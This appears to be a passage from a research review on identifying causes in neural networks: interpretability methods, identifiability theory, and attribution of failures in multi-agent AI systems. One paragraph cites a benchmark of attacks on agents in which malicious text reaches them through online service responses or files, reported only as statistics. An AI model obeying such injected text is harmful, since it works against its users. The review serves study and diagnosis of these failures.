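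Nobody would seriously propose that English verbs agree with gender, and a simple check would refute it, because the model still writes "is" when we change "man" to "woman". The second experiment is more worrying because it tests an algorithm that a careful researcher might believe the model uses. When we add 27 and 64, the units sum to 11, so we carry 1 into the tens. One benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that language models compute a similar carry variable. To test this in Llama 3.1 8B, researchers run "27 and 64" as the base and "18 and 11", which has no carry, as the source. If they replace only the base's carry with the source's, the model should answer 81 instead of 91.

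Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded. Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to make the same swap change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9, instead of 10. The swaps succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every amount. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 7, so a map's success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses the variable the map found.

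They also removed the two directions that the map for 10 relied on. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random directions made no difference on average. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't need those directions, because other components might have compensated for the loss, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

For a third piece of evidence, the researchers moved prompts to points across the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. Prompts with and without a carry formed two separate groups, but both were in a region where the output stayed the same. The output changed only outside this region, along a direction at right angles to the one separating the groups. When they repeated this for real subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, the singular sentences were in the region that produced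 singular verbs and the plural sentences were in the region that produced plural ones.

These results undermine the claim that this map identifies the model's carry variable, but the model could still represent one nonlinearly.

### When is a patching result an illusion?

Researchers had already argued about a similar effect. In 2024, Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda warned of an "interpretability illusion" in subspace patching, the swapping of activations along chosen directions rather than in whole neurons. The illusion can arise when the patched direction combines two others. One differs between inputs, but the rest of the network ignores it. The other is "dormant", meaning that it stays near zero in ordinary runs but would change the output if activated. A swap along the diagonal between the two activates the dormant direction. The example with *g* and *n* has this form, because *n* is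 0 in both sentences. Makelov and colleagues regarded such results as unfaithful to the network because they rely on a direction that the network ignores.

In a reply the same year, Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, argued that relying on such a direction is not in itself a fault, because a genuine representation can also have a part that later layers don't use. Suppose the network places singular subjects at (−1, −1) and plural ones at (1, 1), and later layers use only *n*. The rotated coordinate *u* still accurately describes how the earlier layers store number, even though later layers don't use half of it.

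| | Illusion | Genuine representation |
|---|---|---|
| Base and source | (−1, 0) and (1, 0) | (−1, −1) and (1, 1) |
| After swapping *u* | (0, 1), verb changes | (1, 1), verb changes |
| After swapping *n* alone | (−1, 0), no change | (−1, 1), verb changes |

Wu and colleagues are right that finding a part that later layers don't read doesn't prove an illusion. But the last row shows that Makelov and colleagues had identified a real difference. The part that later layers do read already differs between the two runs in the genuine case but not in the illusion. An investigator who knows the two axes can check this by swapping each one separately, though in a real layer with thousands of dimensions, much of the work is finding the right axes.

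Wu and colleagues also suggested that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a patch, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation. This seems reasonable if the goal is to control a model, since someone who wants plural verbs can get them by changing a parasite feature. It is not enough for investigating a failure, because a change that would have prevented the failure does not necessarily undo any of its causes.

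Sutter and colleagues treat the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features. In their account, later layers may use the first direction for something else, as a language model uses gender to choose "he" or "she", and the second may be active in ordinary runs. They object to combining two directions that are *causally unrelated* in the model. They define this term only informally and offer two signs of it. The features may have nothing to do with each other in the training data, or moving along one direction may leave the other's effect on the output unchanged. Calling a feature a parasite therefore requires judging what the network is likely to connect, which is easy for gender and verbs but harder for addition, where the carry affects the tens digit.

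### A perfect match on the wrong inputs

A match can also mislead even when the map is simple and picks out the right neuron. Suppose the assistant fails on messages mentioning poor sleep because of a single neuron, a flag that switches on when a message mentions sleep. A researcher proposes a different algorithm, in which mentioning *anxiety* turns on a flag that causes the failure. The researcher maps the algorithm's flag to that neuron, and every test message mentions either both poor sleep and anxiety or neither.

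With two kinds of message, there are four combinations of base and source. In all four, the swapped flag determines the output in both the algorithm and the network, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent, even though the algorithm is wrong about what turns the flag on. If the researcher adds mixed messages, which mention only one of the two, there are 16 combinations. The algorithm and the network disagree in the eight where the source is a mixed message, so the accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

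We could defend the algorithm by restricting it to messages that mention both poor sleep and anxiety. Such a restriction is reasonable, because many mechanisms in networks only work on typical inputs. Every prediction is then correct, but the algorithm still gives the wrong cause for every failure it covers, since the actual cause was the mention of poor sleep. The restricted algorithm is therefore adequate for predicting failures but not for explaining a particular one.

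### Do new inputs expose a false match?

Defenders of causal abstraction can fairly argue that researchers should test a map on inputs unlike those used to train it, because a map that has only memorized answers will fail on new inputs. In the 2025 experiments on language models, Sutter and colleagues at first used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names could appear in both. When they tested on entirely new names, they could no longer match the random version of the 410-million-parameter model to the algorithm. The trained version still matched perfectly with a nonlinear map and fairly well with a linear one.

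This is the best evidence that a flexible map can reveal something about a network, but parasite features can pass the same test. Another experiment in *Parasite Features* gave Llama 3.1 8B short reviews of food or entertainment, such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", and trained a map to make the topic control whether the model judged the review positive or negative. When the map was tested on nouns and adjectives it had never seen, swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the target judgement by about 37. The map generalised because the model separates food from entertainment, and praise from criticism, for new words too, even though its ordinary computation does not connect the two distinctions.

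The triage investigators could make the same mistake. Suppose the patient described the heart attack calmly, and the investigators suspect that the assistant's alarm responds only to frightened messages. The network might encode tone to choose a suitable reply, without using it to decide whether to escalate. A learned map could still connect tone to a direction that triggers escalation. Swapping in the tone of a frightened message would then make the assistant escalate, and the developer might retrain it on calm emergencies without fixing the failure. Here the investigators can easily test their suspicion by removing the operator's instruction, rewriting the patient's message in a frightened tone, and seeing whether the assistant escalates.

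To find out whether the instruction blocks the alarm or makes the network skip it, the investigators have to intervene on the activations, because rewriting messages can't distinguish the two. When they restore whole activations from the failed run, as in the tests for blocking and skipping, they use values that occurred together. If they instead restore a single coordinate of a learned map, they can produce a combination of values that no message would cause, and they may learn little from the assistant's response about what happened that evening.

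## Which assumptions and checks narrow the possible explanations?

Before the triage investigators can say what one coordinate of a learned map did that evening, they need a reason to believe that it represents only the alarm. They can assume something about how the network stores concepts and rely on a theorem showing that this leaves only one answer. They can also run checks that rival explanations would fail.

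### Why data alone don't reveal hidden variables

Suppose every message has two hidden properties, urgency and fear, which vary independently. We see only two activations, each depending on both properties, and we want to recover the properties without labelled messages.

This is sometimes possible if the activations are weighted sums of the properties. If urgency and fear are each equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, a plot of the messages fills a square. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same messages fill a diamond. The new coordinates aren't independent, because a message with the most extreme value on one axis must be at 0 on the other. Assuming independence therefore identifies the original axes, apart from their order and scale. But if both properties follow the same bell curve, the plot is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, and no amount of data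 can show which axes are the original ones. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) review these results in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*.

If the activations can be any function of the properties, assuming that the properties are independent is never enough to identify them. For example, people's heights and weights are correlated, but we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height, and we can still work out the weight from the two numbers. We could also keep the weight and replace the height with its percentile among people of the same weight. Both pairs consist of independent variables and reproduce the data exactly, so we can't tell from the data which pair is real.

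Darmois published this construction in the early 1950s, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen developed it in 1999. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), they showed that any data with a positive density (roughly, no impossible combinations of values) have infinitely many descriptions of this kind.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any set of independent hidden variables, infinitely many other sets produce the same data, and each variable in those sets depends on all the original ones. A method that separates the variables in one set must therefore mix those in another.

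The theorem covers arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that a learning method might still favour the right variables in practice. Locatello and colleagues looked for such a tendency by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods and 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the settings affected the results more than the method did. Some models separated the variables well, but the researchers found no way to identify them without labels.

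### What makes recovery possible

Extra information about how the data arose can remove the ambiguity. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe using an observed label, such as the month a message arrived, that changes how the hidden variables are distributed. The recovered variables must then be independent within every month, which excludes false solutions that work only for the pooled data. The proof they sketch requires more periods than hidden variables. Restricting the mixing also helps. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, the percentile construction fails if we assume that small changes in different hidden variables always move the data in perpendicular directions.

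Interventions on the hidden variables are another source of information. The number needed depends on what we assume about the mixing:

- If the data are weighted sums of the hidden variables, one intervention on each variable is enough, as *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) proves.
- With no restriction on the mixing, two interventions on each variable are enough, according to *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023). *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) explains why one may not be: each intervention constrains the solution only near the value to which it sets the variable.
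- Under the more specific model in *Beyond identifiability* (2026), each intervention can change several variables at once, and nobody needs to know which. The number of interventions required grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, so doubling the variables adds only a fixed number of interventions.

Access to a network's weights does not by itself provide such interventions. Investigators can set any activation they like, but the theorems require them to change urgency or fear, and they don't yet know which activations represent those variables. They can change the message instead. Even then, *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) says that intervening on every hidden variable may be impossible.

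### Learning from what changes between two texts

A sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for finding concepts in a language model without labels, is a small network that learns to express the model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Researchers then try to name each feature. The requirement to use few features at a time, called sparsity, does not guarantee that each feature corresponds to a single concept.

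*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) modifies the method by applying the sparsity requirement to the difference between the activations of paired texts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each involve five concepts, but only three differ between the two.

For example, suppose a model stores urgency and fear along two directions. We could describe any change between two messages by the changes in urgency and fear, or by the changes in their sum and difference.

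| What changes | Urgency, fear | Sum, difference |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency rises by 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Fear rises by 3 | 0, 3 | 3, −3 |
| Urgency rises by 2 and fear by 3 | 2, 3 | 5, −1 |

Both descriptions are complete, but in the first two rows the correct one needs one non-zero entry and the mixed one needs two. A method that minimises the average number of non-zero entries will therefore choose urgency and fear.

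The proof needs four assumptions:

1. The activations are weighted sums of the concepts.
2. Each concept that varies has its own direction, which is not a combination of the others'.
3. The changes cover every direction. This fails if, for instance, fear always rises exactly as much as urgency.
4. For each concept, some pairs leave it fixed, and those pairs together change all the other concepts. The sizes of the changes also vary continuously.

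The first three assumptions identify the concepts only up to a linear mixture, so the sum and difference of urgency and fear would satisfy them as well as urgency and fear do. Adding the fourth assumption and the right sparsity limit leaves only the order and scale of the concepts undetermined. No pair has to change only one concept. With three concepts, pairs that change two at a time are enough, provided that each concept stays fixed in some of them.

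If urgency and fear always change together, every pair looks like the last row of the table. Both descriptions then need two numbers, so sparsity does not favor either. In the triage case, this would happen if every emergency message in the data also sounded frightened. The learned feature could be any mixture of urgency and fear, and collecting more such messages would not show which. The investigators would need calm descriptions of heart attacks and frightened messages about minor problems, just as they needed messages that mentioned poor sleep without anxiety.

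Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, using data with known concepts. They measured how closely the learned features correlated with those concepts, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Published sparse autoencoder | Classifier trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
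| Two correlated concepts, one changing per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

As the theory predicts, the method has its largest advantage in the second row, where the concepts are correlated but the pairs separate them. On refusal, it is barely better than an ordinary sparse autoencoder and far worse than a classifier that has the labels.

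### Can investigators check the assumptions?

Researchers can check some of these assumptions in a trained language model. For example, they can write pairs of messages that differ in urgency but not in fear, although rewriting a message may change other things too, as happened when GPT-4o fixed the typos in film reviews. They cannot fully check the fourth assumption, because it covers every concept that varies in the data and nobody has a complete list of those concepts.

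The first assumption fails for concepts that language models store as curves, such as the days of the week. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues used the final layer partly because the theoretical case for weighted sums is strongest there. That layer is of limited use to the triage investigators because the alarm and the instruction have their effects before the final layer.

The theorem also assumes that the number of learned features equals the number of varying concepts, but the number of concepts is unknown for ordinary text. When the researchers allowed more features than concepts, the recovery scores fell substantially, but the features became better at steering activations towards a target concept. A feature can therefore be useful for controlling a model without accurately showing what the model represents.

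Even if the recovery score is perfect, the network might not use urgency to decide whether to escalate, so investigators still have to intervene on the feature and run further checks.

### Comparing a trained network with random ones

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested so many places in the brain that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

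*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that feature attribution, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It proposes running the same analysis on random versions of the network and checking whether the method gives better results on the trained one. The random versions serve as the null, or baseline, for the comparison.

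The researchers tried this on probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a layer's activations. They trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an early language model, then did the same for 20 copies of BERT with random weights, using 1,000 sentences each time. The probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random networks at any layer.

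This does not mean that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. A random network still passes on information about which words a review contains, and a probe can learn by itself that "awful" is a bad sign. The test was also not very sensitive. Its p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (number of random networks + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If even one random network matches the trained one, p rises to 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The trained network's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, so a larger test might have detected it.

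In a second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Every layer seemed informative at first, but only the middle layers did better than the random networks. In a third experiment, probes used Pythia-160M's representations of place names to predict where the places are. The researchers randomised the later layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input words. The embeddings already contained some geographical information, and the final layers of the trained model added more.

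The choice of null determines what a comparison can show. Randomising everything tests whether training matters, while keeping the embeddings tests whether the later layers contribute anything. The null also has to match the explanation in other respects, such as size. Mahale compared short statements based on circuits from GPT-2 small with statements based on random circuits. Among circuits of equal size, the statements based on real circuits disagreed less often (27 per cent of pairs against 42). When all sizes were pooled, they disagreed more often (73 per cent against 68), but a random circuit with more than 1,000 edges touches every component and so always produces the same statement.

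If an explanation does better on the trained network than on a random one, we can rule out that the method would have found the same thing in any network of that design. This test can't distinguish between two explanations that both depend on training. The blocking and skipping accounts of the missed emergency could both pass easily, and so could a parasite feature, because it relies on distinctions that the network learned.

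### Predicting new interventions

An explanation can also fit because researchers adjusted it to the tests they had already run. To detect this, they can set some interventions aside while building the explanation, then check whether it predicts the results of those interventions.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They used words for occupations to learn a direction that changes English to French, then applied it to words for household objects. The direction from the sparse shift autoencoder also worked on the new words, while those from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. Similar failures are common with other methods. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that edits to a model's stored facts can stop working when someone rephrases the question, and that probes fail on new kinds of text.

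The rival explanations must predict different results for the new interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model used to answer a chosen set of causal questions. The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the smallest average error on those questions, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore. If all the questions are about switching the triage alarm and the instruction on or off, the blocking and skipping accounts both have an error of zero. They predict different results for the earlier test for blocking, which switches the alarm on while holding the supposed blocking signal at its value from that evening, so the questions must include that test.

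If an explanation correctly predicts the results of new interventions, it doesn't merely fit the old results. But another explanation could make the same predictions, and a new set of words is not necessarily a new kind of intervention. In Llama 3.1 8B, the false link between a review's topic and its sentiment persisted when the vocabulary changed.

### Testing the method on a known algorithm

Researchers can run a method on a random network to check whether it finds mechanisms that don't exist, but to check whether it finds real ones, they need a network whose algorithm they already know. They can convert a short program directly into weights, or train a small network on a task and use ablation to confirm which parts do what, as Makou and colleagues did with their two-rule transformers.

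The triage investigators could build two small networks that answer every message identically, one that blocks the alarm's signal when the instruction is present and one that skips the alarm. If the planned tests classify both networks as "blocking", the investigators should not trust the same result for the real assistant. If the tests classify both correctly, they can reject the suspicion that their method always favours one answer.

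Researchers still would not know whether the method works on the assistant. A network built from a program may keep each step in its own neurons, while a trained one may spread each step over many neurons and contain backups. There may also be correct descriptions other than the builder's, since even a tiny XOR network can have several. Data with known concepts, like those used for the sparse shift autoencoder, provide a weaker check because researchers know what varied in the text but not what the model did with it.

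### Repeating the analysis in other reasonable ways

If two experts make different but defensible choices in their analysis, one could attribute a behaviour in GPT-2 small to early layers and the other could attribute it to late layers. To address this, Mahale borrowed multiverse analysis from psychology. Before seeing any results, researchers list all the choices a competent analyst might make, then run every combination and report how often each conclusion appears.

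Mahale proposes that a conclusion is stable enough to put in a company's regulatory documents only if at least a fixed share of the analyses reach it. The most lenient threshold in the study was 80 per cent, but only 41 per cent of the analyses reached the most common conclusion.

Agreeing on one choice in advance would help only a little. When all the analysts used the same measure of success, their statements still differed for 59 per cent of pairs, down from 73 per cent. Fixing any other single choice left the figure at 70 per cent or more. Mahale's grid may exaggerate the problem, because some of the measures test different properties of a circuit. Their results can differ without contradicting each other. The share of combinations that produced a circuit also varied greatly between measures. But differences between measures can't explain the 59 per cent, because those analysts all used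 the same one.

If every reasonable analysis reaches the same conclusion, investigators can rule out one arbitrary choice as its cause, but not an error that all the analyses share. For instance, every analyst of the triage assistant might use the same set of emergency messages written in a frightened tone, and any flaw in that set could affect all their results. If the analyses disagree, the most common answer isn't necessarily correct, because how often it appears depends partly on which analyses the researchers chose to include.

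### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to write such assumptions down. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, they propose that a paper should:

1. state in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
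4. test each core assumption, show what happens if it is wrong, or say what result would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu take the idea from economics, where researchers routinely defend the assumptions behind a causal estimate. For activation patching, the assumptions include that the patched components cover all the routes to the output and that the patch does not activate a dormant route. A large change in the output supports neither assumption.

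In a small survey of current practice, one author read ten papers chosen to cover four kinds of method. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None included a full test that could have refuted a core assumption, although three included a partial test. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and three more did so in part.

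In a second survey, two people coded each of 30 papers from only its title, abstract and publication details. Lin and Liu emphasise that none of the 30 had a dedicated section, but such a section would not normally appear in the material the coders saw, so this result is very weak evidence about the papers themselves. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu found that 19 or 26 of the abstracts substituted a score for an argument about identification, depending on how disagreements were resolved. The ten papers read more fully are better evidence, but they were hand-picked and too few to give a rate for the field.

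Lin and Liu ask reviewers to look for real tests, in response to the objection that such sections could become boilerplate. That seems necessary, because stating an assumption does not rule out any rival explanation, although it does show readers where to look for one. For example, if the triage report stated that "no other route carries the alarm's signal to the output", the hospital's own experts would know what to test.

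### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Many researchers doubt that narrowing the possible explanations is worth the effort. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has given up its ambition to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now tries to solve particular safety problems and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real goal. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives the same account. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets engineers predict and control a model, even if another explanation would work equally well.

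Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail on the real goal. This amounts to requiring identifiability. They accept that the requirement varies with the task. A classifier can work with any linear mixture of the concepts. Steering a model requires separating a group of related concepts from the rest, and editing one piece of knowledge requires isolating it.

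Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a more ambitious goal in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a trained network's learned internal structure already contains an explanation of its behaviour, and that a good account should match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. They concede that the best explanation depends on the user's purposes and concepts. Their standard is the right one for distinguishing blocking from skipping, because the two differ only in their intermediate steps. But a flexible enough alignment map can make either account match the network's activations.

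The pragmatists are right about much of what the hospital needs. The rule Z = max(X, Y) shows that the alarm and the instruction both need fixing, and engineers can make and test that repair without knowing how the instruction works. Knowing the mechanism would not guarantee a repair either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that even after researchers have identified and causally tested a mechanism, they may not be able to control the behaviour reliably.

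Assigning the cause for this patient requires distinguishing blocking from skipping, because a different party would be to blame in each case. Successful predictions about alarms and instructions cannot distinguish the two, however many there are.

A repair that relies on the mechanism also needs more evidence. Suppose the developer strengthens the alarm's signal so that the instruction can no longer block it. This could work if the network blocks the signal, but not if it never reads the signal. Trying the repair once with the instruction present would probably expose the mistake. But the hospital may reword its instruction next month, and the developer can't test every wording in advance. To be confident that the repair will still work, the developer must either know how the network handles such instructions or run a wide enough range of tests to rule out the explanations under which the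 repair would fail.

Investigators can identify the cause or choose a repair without settling on a single explanation of the whole network, as long as every explanation in the equivalence class gives the same answer to that question. They might be left with hundreds of circuits that differ in their neurons and edges. If the instruction blocks a working alarm in all of them, every circuit supports the conclusion that the silent alarm caused the failure. But if the network skips the alarm in even one circuit that has passed every test, the cause is still undetermined.

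## How well have investigators found the causes of real failures?

Few published investigations of real failures leave only one possible cause, though some exclude many more rivals than others.

Much of this work concerns AI agents, which are language models that take actions such as searching the web or running code. Several agents may share a task, and they leave a written record of every step. When they give a wrong answer, their developers want to know which agent made the mistake that caused it, and at which step.

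### Who failed, and at which step?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and developers built the other by hand. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs and labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure.

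In this benchmark, a mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and the earliest decisive mistake counts as the cause. This is a but-for test, although the experts applied it by reading the logs and judging what would have happened without the mistake.

In 2025, the best methods identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5 per cent of cases and the responsible step in 14.2 per cent. Accuracy has since risen. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn a run's log into a causal graph and trace errors back through it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to name the step directly.

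| Right step found | Algorithm-generated systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model | 52.4% | 39.3% |

The test sets differ, and some are small. The last figure is 11 runs out of 28, so one more correct answer would have raised it by almost four percentage points.

Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of small models that did badly when prompted directly. With Qwen 7B, a probe found the failing step in 47.6 per cent of the algorithm-generated runs, while prompting found it in at most 14.3 per cent. They conclude that the models encode more about the failing step than their answers show. That may be right, but a probe trained on these labels could also learn where in a run annotators tend to place the error.

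### Do the labels name causes?

A step's position alone can often predict whether it is labelled as the cause of a failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied simulated customer-service agents and found that always naming the last step matched the label in 67 to 96 per cent of failures. Most of these agents had stopped before finishing the task, and by convention the label went to the step where they stopped.

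Naagarajan and Streif then looked for a stricter kind of decisive step, the first action after which the correct actions could no longer fix the customer database. They replayed the runs and found such a step in only 66 of 596 failures. For those 66, always naming the last step as decisive did little better than chance. In the other 530, the agent could still have finished the task when it stopped, and it is doubtful that any single step caused those failures.

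Human annotators often disagree too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), all three annotators agreed on only 16.2 per cent of the steps that at least one marked as causing a failure. Agreement on steps was better in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another benchmark, Who&When Pro, plants a known error in each run so that nobody has to guess the cause, but *DeFA* (2026) notes that even there some failures have several acceptable answers.

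Reading a finished log can't separate a cause from a factor that occurs alongside it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark of attacks on agents. The malicious text reached the agent in a response from an online service in 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6 per cent of the labelled tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that either route is more dangerous.

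Statistics on many failures can also point to the wrong component. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) test a railway inspection system built from several neural networks. They warn against blaming the first network that fails a check, because it may have received a subtle error that earlier checks missed. They instead measure how often each network fails its checks when the whole system fails. This helps investigators decide where to look, but a network that only passes on errors could also get a high score.

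### Replaying a failed run

Investigators can test a suspect step by replacing it and letting the system continue from there. *DoVer* (2025) describes a method that proposes an explanation from the log and then tests it with a targeted change. In *CausalFlow* (2026), Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues have a language model propose three corrections for each step, and they count the step as responsible if any of them makes the run succeed. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7 per cent), but they reran the later steps only on the programming benchmark. On the other three benchmarks, a model predicted what would have happened after the correction.

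A real rerun rules out more explanations, because everything before the replaced step stays the same. But it is informative only if the restored system matches the one that failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether restored systems match in a simulated environment where tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. They saved 24 states and restored each several times. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

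The saved states had left out the run's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the copies met different tool failures from the original. Saving that position as well removed every discrepancy. The final score was the same in all cases, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the problem. No measurement of this kind was reported for any of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed.

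Investigators also have to decide whether to change the agent's record of an action or the action itself. If an agent deleted a file at step 3, removing step 3 from the record does not restore the file. A rerun from that point tests the effect of the record, and the missing file could still cause the failure.

### How a lucky replacement can incriminate a sound step

Many replay methods look for the earliest step whose replacement could make the run succeed. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause as the smallest *j* for which some replacement of step *j* leads to success when all later steps are resampled.

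Suppose an agent has to find the year a company was founded. It writes a sensible search query at step 1, copies the year from the wrong row of a table at step 2, and writes its answer at step 3. Suppose also that it picks the wrong row in 40 per cent of runs, whatever the query.

An investigator replaces the query with another sensible one and reruns the rest. The agent now has a 60 per cent chance of picking the right row. With three attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent, and it rises with more attempts. So the rule will almost certainly identify the query as the root cause, although there was nothing wrong with it.

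The investigator could discover this by rerunning the later steps with the original query, which also succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues reduce the risk by comparing the failed run with a successful one and testing only the steps where the two runs differ. Some risk remains, because the two runs can use different queries that are both sensible.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, noticed that resampling a harmless early step also reruns the later step that caused the failure, which may then go right. Shah therefore resamples each step many times and chooses the latest one whose resampling makes a statistically clear difference to the outcome.

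| Step resampled | Chance that the rerun fails |
|---|---|
| 1. Search query | 40% |
| 2. Reading the table | 40% |
| 3. Writing the answer | 100% |

This correctly picks out step 2. But suppose the agent rechecks the table before answering in 20 per cent of runs, always catches the error when it does, and didn't recheck this time. Resampling step 3 would then correct the answer one time in five. That makes step 3 the latest step where resampling makes a difference, so Shah's rule selects the missing check instead of the misreading. The first rule can also select the wrong step, but one that comes before the error.

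Zhang and colleagues' definition considers only mistakes, so it excludes the sound query. But it also calls for adjusting the later actions "accordingly to ensure correctness" after a mistake is corrected. Taken literally, this could also repair a later, unrelated error, and a harmless typo at step 1 would then count as decisive.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) argues that the order of errors cannot settle which one is responsible for a failure. If an agent wastes part of its budget early on and later misunderstands the task, the waste should count as responsible only if it plausibly kept the agent from avoiding the misunderstanding. The criterion is sensible, but the method relies on a language model to judge whether an error meets it.

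Some failures require two errors. Shah tested a simulated system that fails only if two steps both go wrong, each with a probability of 0.3. Once both have gone wrong, resampling either one lowers the chance of failure by 0.7, from 1 to 0.3. These two effects add up to 1.4, but resampling both steps lowers the chance by only 0.91 (1 − 0.3²). Shapley values split that combined effect equally, giving each step about 0.45. Shah has validated both methods only on small simulated systems with known causes, not on real agents.

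### A counterfactual definition of root cause

Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Probability of Root Cause*, define a root cause for an individual case. A factor, or a set of factors, must meet two conditions:

- Changing it would change the outcome in this case.
- No other factor in the model affects the outcome by way of it.

In one example, an unhealthy diet can lead to heart disease, which can raise blood pressure. The diet is the root cause of a patient's high blood pressure if it caused the heart disease, but the heart disease is the root cause if it would have developed regardless of diet.

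Under this definition, the root cause is the misreading, not the search query. The test is what would have happened in this run if the query had been different but the random draws had stayed the same. Since the misreading did not depend on the query, the agent would still have picked the wrong row and given the same answer. Zhu and colleagues' rule gives a different result because it makes new random draws for every step after the replacement.

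Nobody can observe what the same luck would have produced. With a language model, it isn't clear what "the same luck" means once the text has changed, because the probabilities for the next word have changed too. Shah leaves this problem for future work.

Lu and colleagues prove that we can still calculate the *probability* that a factor is the root cause from ordinary data, if three assumptions hold:

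1. **Monotonicity.** A fault never prevents another fault or the bad outcome.
2. **No confounding.** No hidden factor influences two of the variables.
3. **Cross-world independence.** The luck that determines one variable is independent of the luck that determines another.

They calculate this for a patient who doesn't exercise, eats badly, and has heart disease and high blood pressure. Heart disease has a 72 per cent chance of being a cause by an older measure, but only a 24 per cent chance of being the *root* cause. Exercise and diet together have a 54 per cent chance of being the root cause, and there is a 22 per cent chance that none of the listed factors is.

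The assumptions are much less plausible for AI agents. An early error can trigger a check that catches a later one, which violates monotonicity. The blocking account of the missed emergency also violates it, because the instruction has nothing to suppress when the alarm is silent. Confounding is likely because one model often performs several steps, so a single gap in its knowledge can cause errors in all of them.

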